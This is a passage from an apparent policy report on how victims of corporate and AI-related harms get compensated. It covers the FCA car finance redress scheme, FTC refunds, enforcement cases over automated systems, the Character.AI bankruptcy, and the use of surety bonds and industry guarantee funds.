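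Reviewers read 3,333 files on such loans from 23 lenders. None showed that anyone had told the customer both that the dealer would get a commission and how the arrangement worked. In 40% of the files there was too little evidence to tell whether the customer had been told about commission at all, and the FCA presumed they had not. The FCA also compared about 230,000 agreements and found that interest rates on the main types of discretionary loan were typically 20% to 24% higher than on similar loans with a flat commission. Rates on the flat-commission loans were therefore about 17% lower, so a borrower paying 10% should have paid about 8.3%.

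### What individual complaints achieved

The FCA reported widespread problems in March 2019 and told lenders to deal with any harm they found. It did not order refunds, so customers had to complain. By June 2023 lenders had closed 30,000 of these complaints and rejected 99% of them. More than four million people had complained to a lender by October 2025. The ombudsman had received only about 80,000 cases by March 2025, roughly one for every 150 agreements that the FCA now considers eligible for compensation. The ratio is low partly because the FCA suspended the deadline for lenders to reply from January 2024, which left many people with no answer to challenge.

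These complaints still mattered a lot. The ombudsman ruled for two borrowers in January 2024, and the High Court upheld one of those rulings that December. In August 2025 the Supreme Court held that a lender had treated a customer called Johnson unfairly. The undisclosed commission on his loan was 55% of the total cost of credit, and nobody had told him that the dealer was tied to the lender. Two days later the FCA announced that it would consult on a scheme. It can order one only where people have suffered losses for which a court would grant a remedy, so it needed somebody to go to court first. The FCA had found the problem six years earlier, but a few claimants established that it was unlawful and entitled people to money.

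Most borrowers could not do the same. In a survey the FCA commissioned, 46% of those who knew they might be owed compensation but had not claimed cited uncertainty about their eligibility. The consultation paper reports that 40% of people who could have complained had not done so because the process seemed too complicated.

### Who is in the scheme and what it pays

The final rules came out in March 2026. According to the FCA (2026), 12.1 million agreements from April 2007 to November 2024 qualify, with average compensation of £829. People who have already complained are included automatically, though they must still accept the lender's offer. Lenders must contact everyone else they may owe money to, and those customers have six months to reply if they want to join. Anyone a lender fails to contact can complain until the end of August 2027.

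Suppose someone borrowed £10,000 over four years at 10% in 2018, and the dealer received £700 in commission. At 8.3%, the borrower would have paid about £360 less in interest. The scheme would pay the average of that estimated loss and the commission, £530, plus simple interest of at least 3% a year, or roughly £130 over eight years. About one in three payments is capped so that nobody ends up better off than if the lender had treated them fairly. Around 90,000 people with cases like Johnson's would get the whole commission back with interest.

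Owen doesn't have to show what rate he could have negotiated, which probably nobody could do. The formula assigns him an average loss instead. This could be useful for AI harms, where a firm's records may show that a model treated a group wrongly but not what would have happened to each member otherwise.

The FCA expects three-quarters of eligible customers to take part:

**12.1 million agreements × £829 × 75% ≈ £7.5 billion**

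The FCA forecasts that 75% of customers will take part, down from the 85% it assumed in October 2025. That would leave about £2.5 billion with the lenders. Some of the customers who miss out will have moved house several times since 2007, and some will take the letter for a scam. A scheme that paid people by default would presumably reach more of them, although lenders need to confirm old bank details and some customers may prefer to sue. Still, 75% would be well above the roughly 29% who registered for the second Robodebt settlement.

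Running the scheme would cost lenders another £1.6 billion, for a total of £9.1 billion. The running cost is about £175 for each agreement compensated, compared with the £1,175 the ombudsman service spent on an average case in 2025/26. The ombudsman's cases are disputed, so they should cost more, but the gap is large. The FCA estimates that handling everything through complaints instead would cost over £6 billion more.

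Even with the scheme, Owen may get nothing if his lender goes out of business. The FCA warns in *Car finance claims* (2024), a customer guide it has since updated, that Britain's compensation fund for failed financial firms does not cover this kind of borrowing.

### Suspended before anyone was paid

The finance arms of Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Crédit Agricole have challenged the scheme in the Upper Tribunal, as has Consumer Voice, a group that helps people claim compensation. On 1 July 2026 the tribunal suspended parts of the scheme (FCA, 2026). Lenders don't have to calculate or pay compensation until the case ends, but most of their other duties remain, including telling complainants when they are owed nothing. For loans from April 2014 onwards, lenders had to send those letters by 18 November, but the scheme has so far not required them to pay any compensation.

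FStech's *Lenders accuse FCA of working backwards on £9.1bn redress scheme* reports that Mercedes-Benz objects to a "one-size-fits-all approach" and accuses the regulator of deciding that commission was harmful before working out how to prove it. According to City AM's *Motor finance*, Consumer Voice, by contrast, argues that the FCA has read the Supreme Court's ruling in a way that excludes most complaints and leaves motorists out of pocket.

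The lenders have some evidence that full disclosure would not have changed every borrower's decision. The FCA acknowledged in its consultation paper that lenders who began disclosing commission in full after a court ruling in October 2024 had seen little or no change in customer behaviour. But it argued that competition takes longer than a few months to respond, and that the Supreme Court had not required Johnson to prove he would have declined the loan. The FCA's finding on discretionary commission, where the dealer had a direct reason to raise the rate, seems to me much firmer than its finding on high flat commission, because the link between commission and cost was not statistically significant for flat-fee loans as a whole.

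The FCA also made a mistake, putting a small group of loans in the wrong category when calculating the 17% (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors and asks Barclays to pause settlement*). Correcting this should move the figure by less than one percentage point and the average payment by less than £10. The regulator discovered the errors while preparing its defence (Business Quarter, 2026, *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors*). The FCA has asked Barclays to pause its early settlement offers. Which?'s *Car finance mis-selling compensation* describes Barclays as the first major lender to make such offers.

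The tribunal will hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027. Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty* reports that the tribunal postponed the hearing so that experts could give evidence and the FCA would have to explain its calculations. If the scheme survives and nobody appeals, payments should begin in 2027, eight years after the regulator first reported the problem. If the scheme does not survive, the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* (2026) says that lenders might go back to answering complaints one by one within eight weeks, or the FCA might consult on a new scheme that would pay nobody until 2028 or later. A single order can reach 12.1 million agreements, but that also lets a single lawsuit stop all the payments, which could not happen to 80,000 separate ombudsman cases.

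### How the Federal Trade Commission returns money

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. When it wins or settles a case, the firm pays a sum, and the agency or a contractor sends cheques or PayPal payments to people on the firm's customer list. Where the list is incomplete, people have to fill in a claim form, which can greatly reduce how many are paid. The FTC's study *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) found that in the median private settlement requiring a claim, only 9% of the people contacted filed one.

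In April 2021 the US Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of getting refunds. *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* concerned a payday lender that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The justices ruled unanimously that the section of law the agency had relied on for decades lets it ask a court to stop a practice but not to make the firm pay the money back. The agency can still seek refunds directly if a firm has broken a specific FTC rule or certain statutes. Otherwise it must first win an internal proceeding, then show in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This second route normally covers only conduct in the previous three years.

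A new kind of harm from AI is unlikely to have its own rule, so it will tend to fall under the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, where refunds are now hardest to get. Firms may still agree to refunds in a settlement, but they have less reason to when the agency would struggle to win the money in court.

The FTC told Congress in 2021 that its cases had returned $11.2 billion to consumers in the previous five years. From 2021 to 2024 the annual total was between $300 million and $500 million. The ruling probably explains only part of the fall, because much of the earlier sum seems to have come from one settlement over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Large refunds remain possible where a specific statute applies. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $1.5 billion in refunds, plus a $1 billion penalty, over how it signed people up to its Prime subscription. Customers who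 had hardly used Prime were to get up to $51 automatically, and others had to claim.

### What victims got in cases about automated systems

The sums have been much smaller in cases about software used to evaluate or monitor people. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) brought one of the cases below, and the FTC brought the rest, including the tenant-screening case, which it brought jointly with another regulator.

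| Case (all 2023) | Alleged wrong | Paid by the firm | Sent to or set aside for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup (EEOC) | Software rejected older applicants automatically | $365,000 | Up to about $1,800 each |
| Ring | Staff and hackers could watch customers' home videos, some of which the firm also used to train algorithms | $5.8 million | About $48 each |
| TransUnion's rental screening business | Inaccurate eviction records in tenant reports | $15 million | $11 million in total |
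| Amazon's Alexa | Kept children's voice recordings | $25 million | Nothing |
| Rite Aid | Facial recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | Nothing | Nothing |

iTutorGroup used a simple age limit, not machine learning, but it is the closest thing to a success for rejected job applicants. One woman applied, was turned down, and applied again with a more recent date of birth. The company offered her an interview. She complained to the EEOC, which obtained money for more than 200 applicants, nearly all of whom could not have known why they were rejected. A single complaint therefore repaired the notice and claim steps for everybody else, because a public body could follow it into the firm's records.

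The TransUnion case resembles Nadia's. Here too, a regulator could find out how many other people had the same problem with their files, which she couldn't. Rite Aid's shoppers were worse off. Staff followed some of them around the shop or accused them in front of others, but a shopper who pays in cash and leaves has given no name or address. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, but it had nobody to send a cheque to even if there had been money, and the company was in bankruptcy at the time.

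### Complaints compared with inspections

Regulators usually cannot examine every firm, so they either let complaints guide them or choose targets themselves. The best-known test of complaints as a guide concerns American wage law, not AI. For each industry, *Why Complain?* (2005), by David Weil and Amanda Pyles, compared the number of pay complaints workers made to the federal Wage and Hour Division with an estimate, from a large household survey, of how many workers were illegally denied overtime pay. On average there was one complaint for about every 130 violations. The industries with the most violations were often not the ones with the most complaints, so an inspector who followed the complaints would have missed some of the worst employers.

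The figure of 130 depends on people accurately reporting their hours and pay in a survey, and it could easily be 80 or 200. The mismatch between industries matters more. Janice Fine, Daniel Galvin and colleagues found the same mismatch in 2020 when they compared federal complaints with survey estimates of pay below the minimum wage. Fear is one reason for it. In *Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers* (2009), a survey of 4,387 low-wage workers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, 43% of those who had complained to their employer or tried to form a union reported illegal retaliation. Complaints are likely to be an even poorer guide to harms caused by software that people can't see, because workers at least know roughly how many hours they worked.

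There is also direct evidence that inspections work without a complaint. California's workplace safety agency picked some firms for inspection at random, which let David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. Injuries were 9.4% lower at the inspected workplaces, with no sign of lost jobs. This is evidence about prevention rather than compensation, but workers who avoid an injury don't need to claim for it.

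Complaints are still useful to regulators because they help show where to look, as in the iTutorGroup case, and one report from a warehouse can lead an inspector to check everybody's pay. Unprompted inspections also depend on how well the inspector does the job, as New York's weak reviews of bias audits showed. A sensible regulator would probably follow up complaints and also assign some staff to industries that produce suspiciously few.

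### Budgets and changes of government

Staff numbers limit how many inspections regulators can carry out. The US Wage and Hour Division had fewer than 800 investigators in 2023 and closed around 20,000 cases a year, while the country had nearly 12 million workplaces. If it chose workplaces at random, it would visit each one about once every 600 years. Britain's Fair Work Agency has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The FTC had about 1,300 staff in 2024, fewer than at the end of the 1970s, and they cover competition as well as consumer protection. It can bring a few dozen substantial consumer cases a year and will choose those with many victims or a strong legal basis, so it is unlikely to act for someone harmed by a small firm's faulty software.

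Governments also change their minds about enforcement. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, had obtained about $21 billion for consumers in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief by early 2025. In February 2025 its new acting director told staff to stop almost all work, and in April the administration tried to dismiss around 1,500 of its 1,700 employees. Lawsuits held up the dismissals, but that summer Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half. The bureau also abandoned many of its lawsuits and cancelled a 2024 order requiring Navy Federal Credit Union to refund more than $80 million in overdraft fees. Supporters of the cuts say the bureau had exceeded its powers and burdened lenders.

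In December 2025 the FTC also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write fake product reviews, citing the administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI. The order had not included refunds, so no victim lost one. But a customer who depends on a regulator can lose her remedy when an election changes the regulator's priorities, whereas a private right of action lasts until the legislature repeals it. The job applicants suing Workday, for example, have continued their case although they can no longer expect much federal help.

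### Harms that records don't show

The FCA could design its scheme because lenders have records of the contract, interest rate and commission for nearly every loan. A company that screens job applicants has their scores, but it may not know whom the employer hired or why. Even with perfect records, a regulator could not tell which of 200 rejected candidates would have got the job. It could follow the FCA and order that everyone in the affected group be paid the average loss, which was $300 each in the earlier example of a $60,000 job. Employers would surely object that most of those people had lost nothing, as Mercedes-Benz does now.

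Firms may also lack records because they never made them or have deleted them. The FCA presumed that a lender with no record of a disclosure had not made one, so that lenders did not benefit from poor files. An AI regulator could apply the same presumption to firms that keep no logs, but it would need the legal power to do so and a way to find the people affected.

### Fines that victims never see

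Fines usually go to the state, so a regulator can win a large sum while victims get nothing. Facebook's facial recognition allows an unusually direct comparison between two US states, because it scanned people's photos in the same way everywhere. In Illinois, individuals can sue over the unauthorised use of their biometric data. A group lawsuit there settled for $650 million, and in 2022 more than a million people began to receive about $400 each, although only around a fifth of those entitled had claimed. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue under the equivalent law. Texas settled with Facebook's owner, Meta, for $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice the Illinois amount, and the money went to the state.

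The CFPB had a better way to use penalties, which it pays into a fund for victims of firms that can't compensate them. In December 2024 it announced that the fund would pay $1.8 billion, an average of about $420 each, to 4.3 million customers of a group of credit-repair companies that had filed for bankruptcy. These payments depended on the bureau having collected enough from other firms and continuing to operate, rather than on the bankrupt companies having money left.

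Sometimes the state can't collect either. Clearview AI built a search engine for faces from billions of photos that it had copied from the internet without asking. These are the fines that European authorities have imposed:

| Authority | Fine |
|---|---|
| Italy (2022) | €20 million |
| Greece (2022) | €20 million |
| France (2022) | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
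| Netherlands (2024) | €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom (2022) | £7.5 million, still in dispute |

The four EU countries' fines come to almost €96 million, and Clearview has largely avoided paying. It has no office or known assets in the EU, and American courts generally do not enforce another country's regulatory fines. A British tribunal cancelled the UK fine in 2023 because Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

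Even if Clearview paid in full, the people in its database would receive nothing from these fines. Those in the United States have done slightly better by suing. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of a group lawsuit brought largely under the Illinois law. The claimants got a 23% stake, then worth about $52 million, because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. How much they eventually receive depends on how well the company does.

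## The Character.AI bankruptcy, bonds and guarantee funds

Clearview's claimants accepted a stake in the company because it could not afford to pay them much cash. People with claims against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities, may have less to share. Families sued the company over their children's deaths and injuries, and it agreed to settle those cases. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with other claims still open. Its reported debts and sale price can be used to test two ways of paying victims when a firm can't. One is a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the firm fails to meet its obligations. The other is a guarantee fund, a pool usually financed by a levy on the whole industry.

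### From the first lawsuit to the auction

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. In August 2024 Google rehired both and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). According to press reports at the time, much of the money bought out the company's investors. Two months later Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after forming an attachment to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character.

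A.F., a mother from East Texas, told a Senate subcommittee that her lawsuit over harm to her son's mental and physical health was the second of its kind in the country (*Testimony of A.F*, 2025). She said the company had pushed the family into arbitration, a private process that replaces a court, and had argued that its terms limited its liability to $100. In another minor's case in Texas, an arbitrator found that some of the claims fell outside the arbitration clause, and a federal magistrate judge let them return to court in October 2025 (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025).

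The most important ruling came in Garcia's case in May 2025. Character.AI had argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech, but the judge declined to accept this at that early stage. She also allowed the claim that the app was a defective product, to the extent that it concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. The plaintiffs' law firm Wisner Baum notes that the core claims for product liability and wrongful death could therefore proceed. Neither the ruling nor any jury decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

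In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle five cases brought by families in several states, including Garcia's, without admitting liability. The companies did not disclose the terms. By July a Character.AI spokesperson had told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, for *Social media on steroids* (2026), that the company had reached "a comprehensive settlement of all claims" in the families' lawsuits. But MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) shows that at the end of July the agreements with Colorado minors still needed a judge's approval, as settlements for children often do.

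The Kentucky Attorney General's later suit, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, names both founders as defendants alongside the company. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. The law firm Gibbs Mura was still looking for families to represent, and told them that the January settlements had not ended the other lawsuits.

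Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits were only part of the reason. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites reporting by 404 Media that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year and was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August.

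The lawsuits also made the company harder to sell, which helped lower the price of the assets that might have compensated the unpaid victims. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports a declaration by the company's investment banker. The banker said that an earlier bank had approached about 28 possible buyers, who liked the product but thought the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great.

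At the auction on 1 December, a new investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform. Disney's $20 million bid won it a permanent licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own account, values the platform bid at over $32 million, including "other valuable consideration". *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. A court hearing on both sales was due on 7 and 8 December.

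### What bankruptcy does to an injury claim

Suppose that Elena's 15-year-old daughter spent months talking to one of the company's chatbots, harmed herself and needed hospital treatment. Elena sued in the summer of 2026. Her lawsuit stopped on 12 October, because a bankruptcy filing in the United States automatically halts nearly all lawsuits against the bankrupt company. Bankruptcy also halted a lawsuit by two voice actors who accused the AI voice company Lovo of training on recordings of them. *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the judge froze their case within weeks of a hearing on whether to dismiss it. The halt protects other claimants as well as the company, because it stops the quickest claimants from taking everything.

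Elena must next file a claim form with the bankruptcy court by a deadline the court sets, usually some months after the company files for bankruptcy. If she misses it, she will probably get nothing from the company. A child can often sue over an injury until some time after her 18th birthday, but the bankruptcy deadline generally applies to her as well, so she can lose within months a claim she would otherwise have had years to bring.

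Elena knows about the bankruptcy because she has a lawyer, but most users don't have one. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company asked to inform its past and present users through its blog and platform instead of writing to them. It did not regard them as creditors and thought that even emailing them all would cost too much. Very few of the 163 million have a claim, so it makes sense not to write to them all. But a teenager whose parents made her delete the app after a crisis is among the people least likely to see a notice in it. Users other than Elena therefore again face the problem of finding out about a process that may affect them.

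If the company disputes Elena's claim, somebody has to decide what it is worth. She keeps the right to have an ordinary federal court decide this, with a jury if she wants one, because bankruptcy judges cannot try injury claims. In practice, most claimants in a bankruptcy settle. Elena would then wait in line behind other creditors:

| Order | Who gets paid | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secured creditors, from the assets pledged to them | A bank with a claim on the company's equipment |
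| 2 | Costs of the bankruptcy | Lawyers, bankers and bills since the filing |
| 3 | Creditors with priority | Recent wages up to a limit, and some taxes |
| 4 | Unsecured creditors | Most suppliers, and injured people such as Elena |
| 5 | Shareholders | Founders and investors |

Each group normally gets its money before the next gets anything, and the members of a group share what is left in proportion to what the company owes them. Congress has put people injured by drunk drivers in the third group, but people injured by a defective product stay in the fourth. The company can also ask to pay some suppliers early. Character.AI sought permission to pay up to $2.5 million in old bills from companies that store its data and run its platform. Without them it might have had no platform to sell, so the payments could leave more money for everyone. But Elena doesn't supply anything the company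 needs, so nobody will ask to pay her early.

Elena can't turn to the buyer either. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), on Character.AI's blog, states that the company wanted to sell its assets free of claims to the fullest extent bankruptcy law allows. The new owner can keep the chatbots running, but her claim is against what remains of the old company.

### Google, the settlements and insurance

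Elena's best hope may be Google, which is not bankrupt. Lawyers for the earlier families argued that Google bore some responsibility because the founders developed the underlying technology while working there. The automatic halt normally protects only the bankrupt company, so a claim against Google or the founders can continue. Even so, after Camp Mystic, a Texas summer camp, filed for bankruptcy, families whose daughters had died in the 2025 flood there had to ask the court whether they could keep suing certain individuals, as Casady (2026) reports in *'Heaven's 27' Families Seek Clarity from Bankruptcy Court*. Under the US Supreme Court's 2024 Purdue Pharma ruling, a bankruptcy plan generally cannot free outsiders such as Google from claims unless the claimants agree.

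Google was a defendant in the first lawsuits, which probably helps explain why they settled. But a claim against Google is harder to win than one against Character.AI, because a jury would have to accept that a company that invested in another firm, licensed its technology and hired its founders was responsible for that firm's app. Most AI start-ups have no such company behind them.

It is not publicly known how much the families in the earlier settlements were to receive, how the companies split the cost, or whether the money arrived before 12 October. A family still waiting for money from Google should get it, but one waiting for money from Character.AI may have only an unsecured claim, like Elena's. Families who were paid in time may have to give the money back, because a bankrupt company can sometimes recover what it paid to creditors in the 90 days before it filed. For Character.AI that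 period began on 14 July, and the Colorado settlements were still awaiting approval on 31 July, so any payment the company made on them after that would fall within it. Money from Google or an insurer would be much harder to take back.

At least some of these families also had to share their settlement with lawyers. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists a February 2026 dispute in which an Orlando law firm demanded a cut of the pending Garcia settlement and a former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless".

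It is unclear whether Character.AI had liability insurance that would cover such injuries. If it did, Elena could ask the bankruptcy judge to let her continue her lawsuit to collect only what the policy would pay, since this would take little from other creditors. But companies choose how much insurance to buy, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies.

### How a surety bond works

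If a state required a chatbot company to post a $5 million surety bond, the company would pay a surety, usually a specialist insurer, a yearly fee for promising to pay people the company harmed. Elena would have to show that the company owed her money and had not paid. The surety would then pay her, up to the limit of the bond, and demand the money back from the company.

Unlike an insurer, which expects some claims and bears the loss itself, a surety expects to lose almost nothing because it recovers what it pays. It therefore assesses a company much as a bank assesses a borrower, by checking its accounts, and it may demand collateral. For a small firm, it often makes the owners promise to repay it personally. Such a promise can make them liable despite limited liability, which protected the director of the events venue that owed Nadine Fallone nearly £65,000.

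The fee depends mainly on how likely the surety is to get its money back. A sound firm might pay 1% to 3% of the bond each year and a shaky one 10% or more, so a $5 million bond might cost from $50,000 to over $500,000 a year. A firm that no surety trusts cannot buy one. Companies should therefore have to buy a bond when they are raising money. In 2023 Character.AI raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion and could easily have afforded one. By September 2026, when it was losing $8 million a month, it probably could not have found a surety willing to sign.

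A bond also has disadvantages for victims. It pays only up to a fixed limit, and the surety can dispute a claim as an insurer can. A surety can normally cancel after giving notice, although it stays responsible for harm that happened while the bond was in force. A rule for chatbots would have to make that responsibility last for years, since parents may take a long time to find a child's conversations.

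### What $5 million would have covered

California requires self-driving car makers to show that they can pay $5 million, so the same sum is a natural one to try on Character.AI. If both sales go through, the cash left to come in is:

**$24.7 million + $20 million − $7.5 million = $37.2 million**

Disney paid the $7.5 million before the bankruptcy. Character.AI has probably spent it, since it would have covered less than a month of losses at the August rate. The non-cash part of the winning bid doesn't give anyone money.

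Now suppose that $12.2 million goes to the first three groups in the table, leaving $25 million, and that the $50 million in reported debts consists entirely of ordinary unsecured debts. Elena and nine other claimants have each proved losses of $2 million. Only the sale prices, Disney's advance and the $50 million are real. The injured people's claims come to $20 million, and everyone in the fourth group gets the same share:

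**$25 million ÷ ($50 million + $20 million) ≈ 36%**

Elena would receive about $714,000 of her $2 million. A $5 million bond reserved for the ten injured people would pay each of them another $500,000, bringing her total to about $1.2 million, or 61%, and leaving her almost $800,000 short. The surety would become a creditor too, but American bankruptcy law generally makes it wait until the people it paid have recovered in full.

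How far the same bond goes depends mostly on the kind of harm:

| People with proven losses | Loss each | Total | Share covered by a $5 million bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 customers wrongly charged | $900 | $2.7 million | 100% |
| 10 injured people | $2 million | $20 million | 25% |
| 100 injured people | $2 million | $200 million | 2.5% |

The first row would suit people with small claims like Nadia's. The last row is plausible. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in the Garcia case, told the Bureau that about 250 people had contacted her organisation about harm they blamed on chatbots. Their complaints concern several companies, and many of them may not have a legal claim, but these are only the people who contacted one small organisation.

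A bond would not have helped people without a proven claim against the company, or users who never heard of the deadline. It probably wouldn't have covered the penalties that states sought. Excluding them would have helped Elena, because Kentucky and Pennsylvania were on the company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors and may compete with her for the $25 million.

### Self-driving cars, oil wells and holidays

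Since 2014, California has required any manufacturer that wants to test self-driving cars on public roads to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or proof that it can cover the sum itself. The amount applies to the company, however many cars it runs.

The closest thing to a test of this rule came in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. News reports in 2024 put her settlement at between $8 million and $12 million, more than the rule's minimum for a whole fleet. She was paid, presumably because General Motors backed Cruise. There seems to be no public case of an injured person collecting from a bond under the rule, so it is evidence that a state can impose such a requirement on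 an AI industry but little evidence of how bonds perform when a developer fails.

Bonds have a much longer record in the American oil and gas industry. Companies that drill on federal land must post a bond in case they go bankrupt before plugging their wells, since unplugged wells can leak gas and pollute water. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the government held an average of $2,122 in bonds for each well. Cleaning up a well cost about $20,000 in a cheap case and $145,000 in an expensive one, so the average bond would pay for between 1% and 11% of the work. The government had set the minimum bonds in the 1950s and 1960s and never raised them for inflation. A 2024 rule increased the minimum for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000, but the Trump administration has been reconsidering it. Taxpayers cover the difference, and in 2021 Congress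 set aside $4.7 billion for abandoned wells, including those on state and private land.

The bonds were too low partly because a higher bond costs a known group of companies money every year, while a low one harms people who can't yet be identified. A bond for AI developers would probably face the same pressure to stay low. Tying the amount to inflation would fix part of the problem, and tying it to the number of users would fix more. Faisal reports that the company had more than 21 million American accounts, so a bond of $1 per account would have come to over $21 million, enough for Elena and the other nine claimants in the example.

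But even a modest bond can make firms more careful. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Judson Boomhower (2019) studied what happened when Texas began to require financial security from oil and gas operators that could previously escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small operators did much less environmental damage and produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. The study is good evidence that the prospect of bankruptcy had made small firms careless. It also confirms that a bond pushes some of them out of the market, which was desirable here because those that left tended to be the worst polluters.

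Travel protection comes closest to a success. When the British tour operator Thomas Cook collapsed on 23 September 2019, about 140,000 customers were abroad. The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates airlines and air package holidays, chartered aircraft and flew them home over two weeks. Customers who had paid for a future package holiday could claim a refund. The money came mainly from the Air Travel Trust, a fund to which travel companies pay £2.50 for each customer on a protected holiday. In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, reported that the collapse was expected to cost the fund £481 million. The government also paid to fly home people without protection.

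Britain relied mostly on individual bonds from tour operators until 2008, when the charge per customer largely replaced them. A company's bond has to be large enough to cover its collapse, which is hard to arrange for a company as big as Thomas Cook. A common fund can also use money from companies that are still trading, and the trust had bought insurance as well.

However, the fund did not cover customers whom Thomas Cook had injured, for example by food poisoning or a hotel accident. The company had covered much of this risk itself instead of insuring it, so those customers became unsecured creditors. In November 2019 the government promised a capped fund for people with the most serious injuries, but Parliament never passed a law to create one. The protection therefore worked very well for the price of a holiday, the loss legislators had planned for, but did not help people in Elena's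 position.

### Funds for awards that nobody pays

In the United States, investors usually have to take disputes with their brokers to arbitration run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator. Most of these cases don't involve AI. An arbitrator's award is binding, but the broker may have no money to pay it. In 2000 the Government Accountability Office estimated that investors had not received about 80% of the $161 million that arbitrators awarded them in 1998. Payment later improved. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, found that brokers had not fully paid nearly one in three awards from 2013, leaving about $62 million unpaid. In 2017 the share was above a third, close to the 35% of British tribunal winners who got nothing in the 2013 survey.

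FINRA suspends firms and brokers that don't pay arbitration awards. This gives those who want to stay in the business a reason to pay, but many of those who owe money have already left it. Some small brokerages need only $5,000 or $50,000 in capital, depending on what they do, and federal rules do not require them to insure against bad advice. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces cash and shares that go missing when a brokerage fails, but it doesn't pay arbitration awards for bad advice.

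PIABA has called for a national pool to pay these awards. Split among about 630,000 registered brokers, the $62 million from 2013 would have cost roughly $100 each. Brokers object that they would be paying for competitors who behaved badly and undercut them, and Congress has not created a pool.

Australia did create one, and its history shows that brokers have reason to worry about the cost. The Compensation Scheme of Last Resort opened in April 2024 and pays up to A$150,000 to someone who has won a case at the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, the country's financial ombudsman, against a firm that can't pay. It covers four kinds of business, including financial advice and mortgage broking. The firms in each category together normally pay no more than A$20 million a year.

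Financial advice went far over that limit within two years. The scheme expected advice to cost A$67.3 million in 2025/26, and the government spread the A$47.3 million excess over many other kinds of financial firm. The first estimate for 2026/27 was A$137.5 million for the whole scheme, most of it for advice. Much of the cost comes from one firm, Dixon Advisory, which had put clients' retirement savings into risky property funds belonging to its own group. It went into administration in 2022, leaving more than 2,000 complaints, while its parent company stayed in business.

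Split among the country's roughly 15,500 financial advisers, the A$67.3 million comes to about A$4,300 each. A careful adviser in a small town understandably resents this, particularly when the parent of the firm that caused the losses is still trading. But the cost was high because people had lost a great deal of money. Without the scheme, Dixon's clients would have borne all of those losses, and they had even less control over the firm than its competitors did.

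Britain's Financial Services Compensation Scheme has run since 2001 and is broader. It pays customers of failed banks, insurers, brokers and advisers, and the rest of the industry funds it through a levy. It pays up to £85,000 for bad investment advice. A customer doesn't have to win a case at the ombudsman first. The scheme examines the claim itself, pays if it is valid, and then takes over the customer's right to pursue the failed firm. This makes it easier to bring a claim as well as to get paid. In Australia, a customer has to complete the whole complaint before the country's scheme will help.

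The British scheme covers only regulated activities, and customers often don't know which ones those are. London Capital & Finance, a firm that sold high-risk bonds to savers, collapsed in 2019 owing £237 million to about 11,600 people. The firm was authorised, but issuing the bonds was not a regulated activity, so the scheme could compensate only customers who had also received misleading advice from the firm, fewer than 3,000 people. After a campaign and an inquiry that criticised the regulator, the government paid most of the others up to 80% of their losses. Marta, who lost £20,000 after asking a general chatbot about her pension, would have no claim on the scheme even if the developer went bankrupt, because no regulator had authorised it to give advice.

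### Proposals for AI developers

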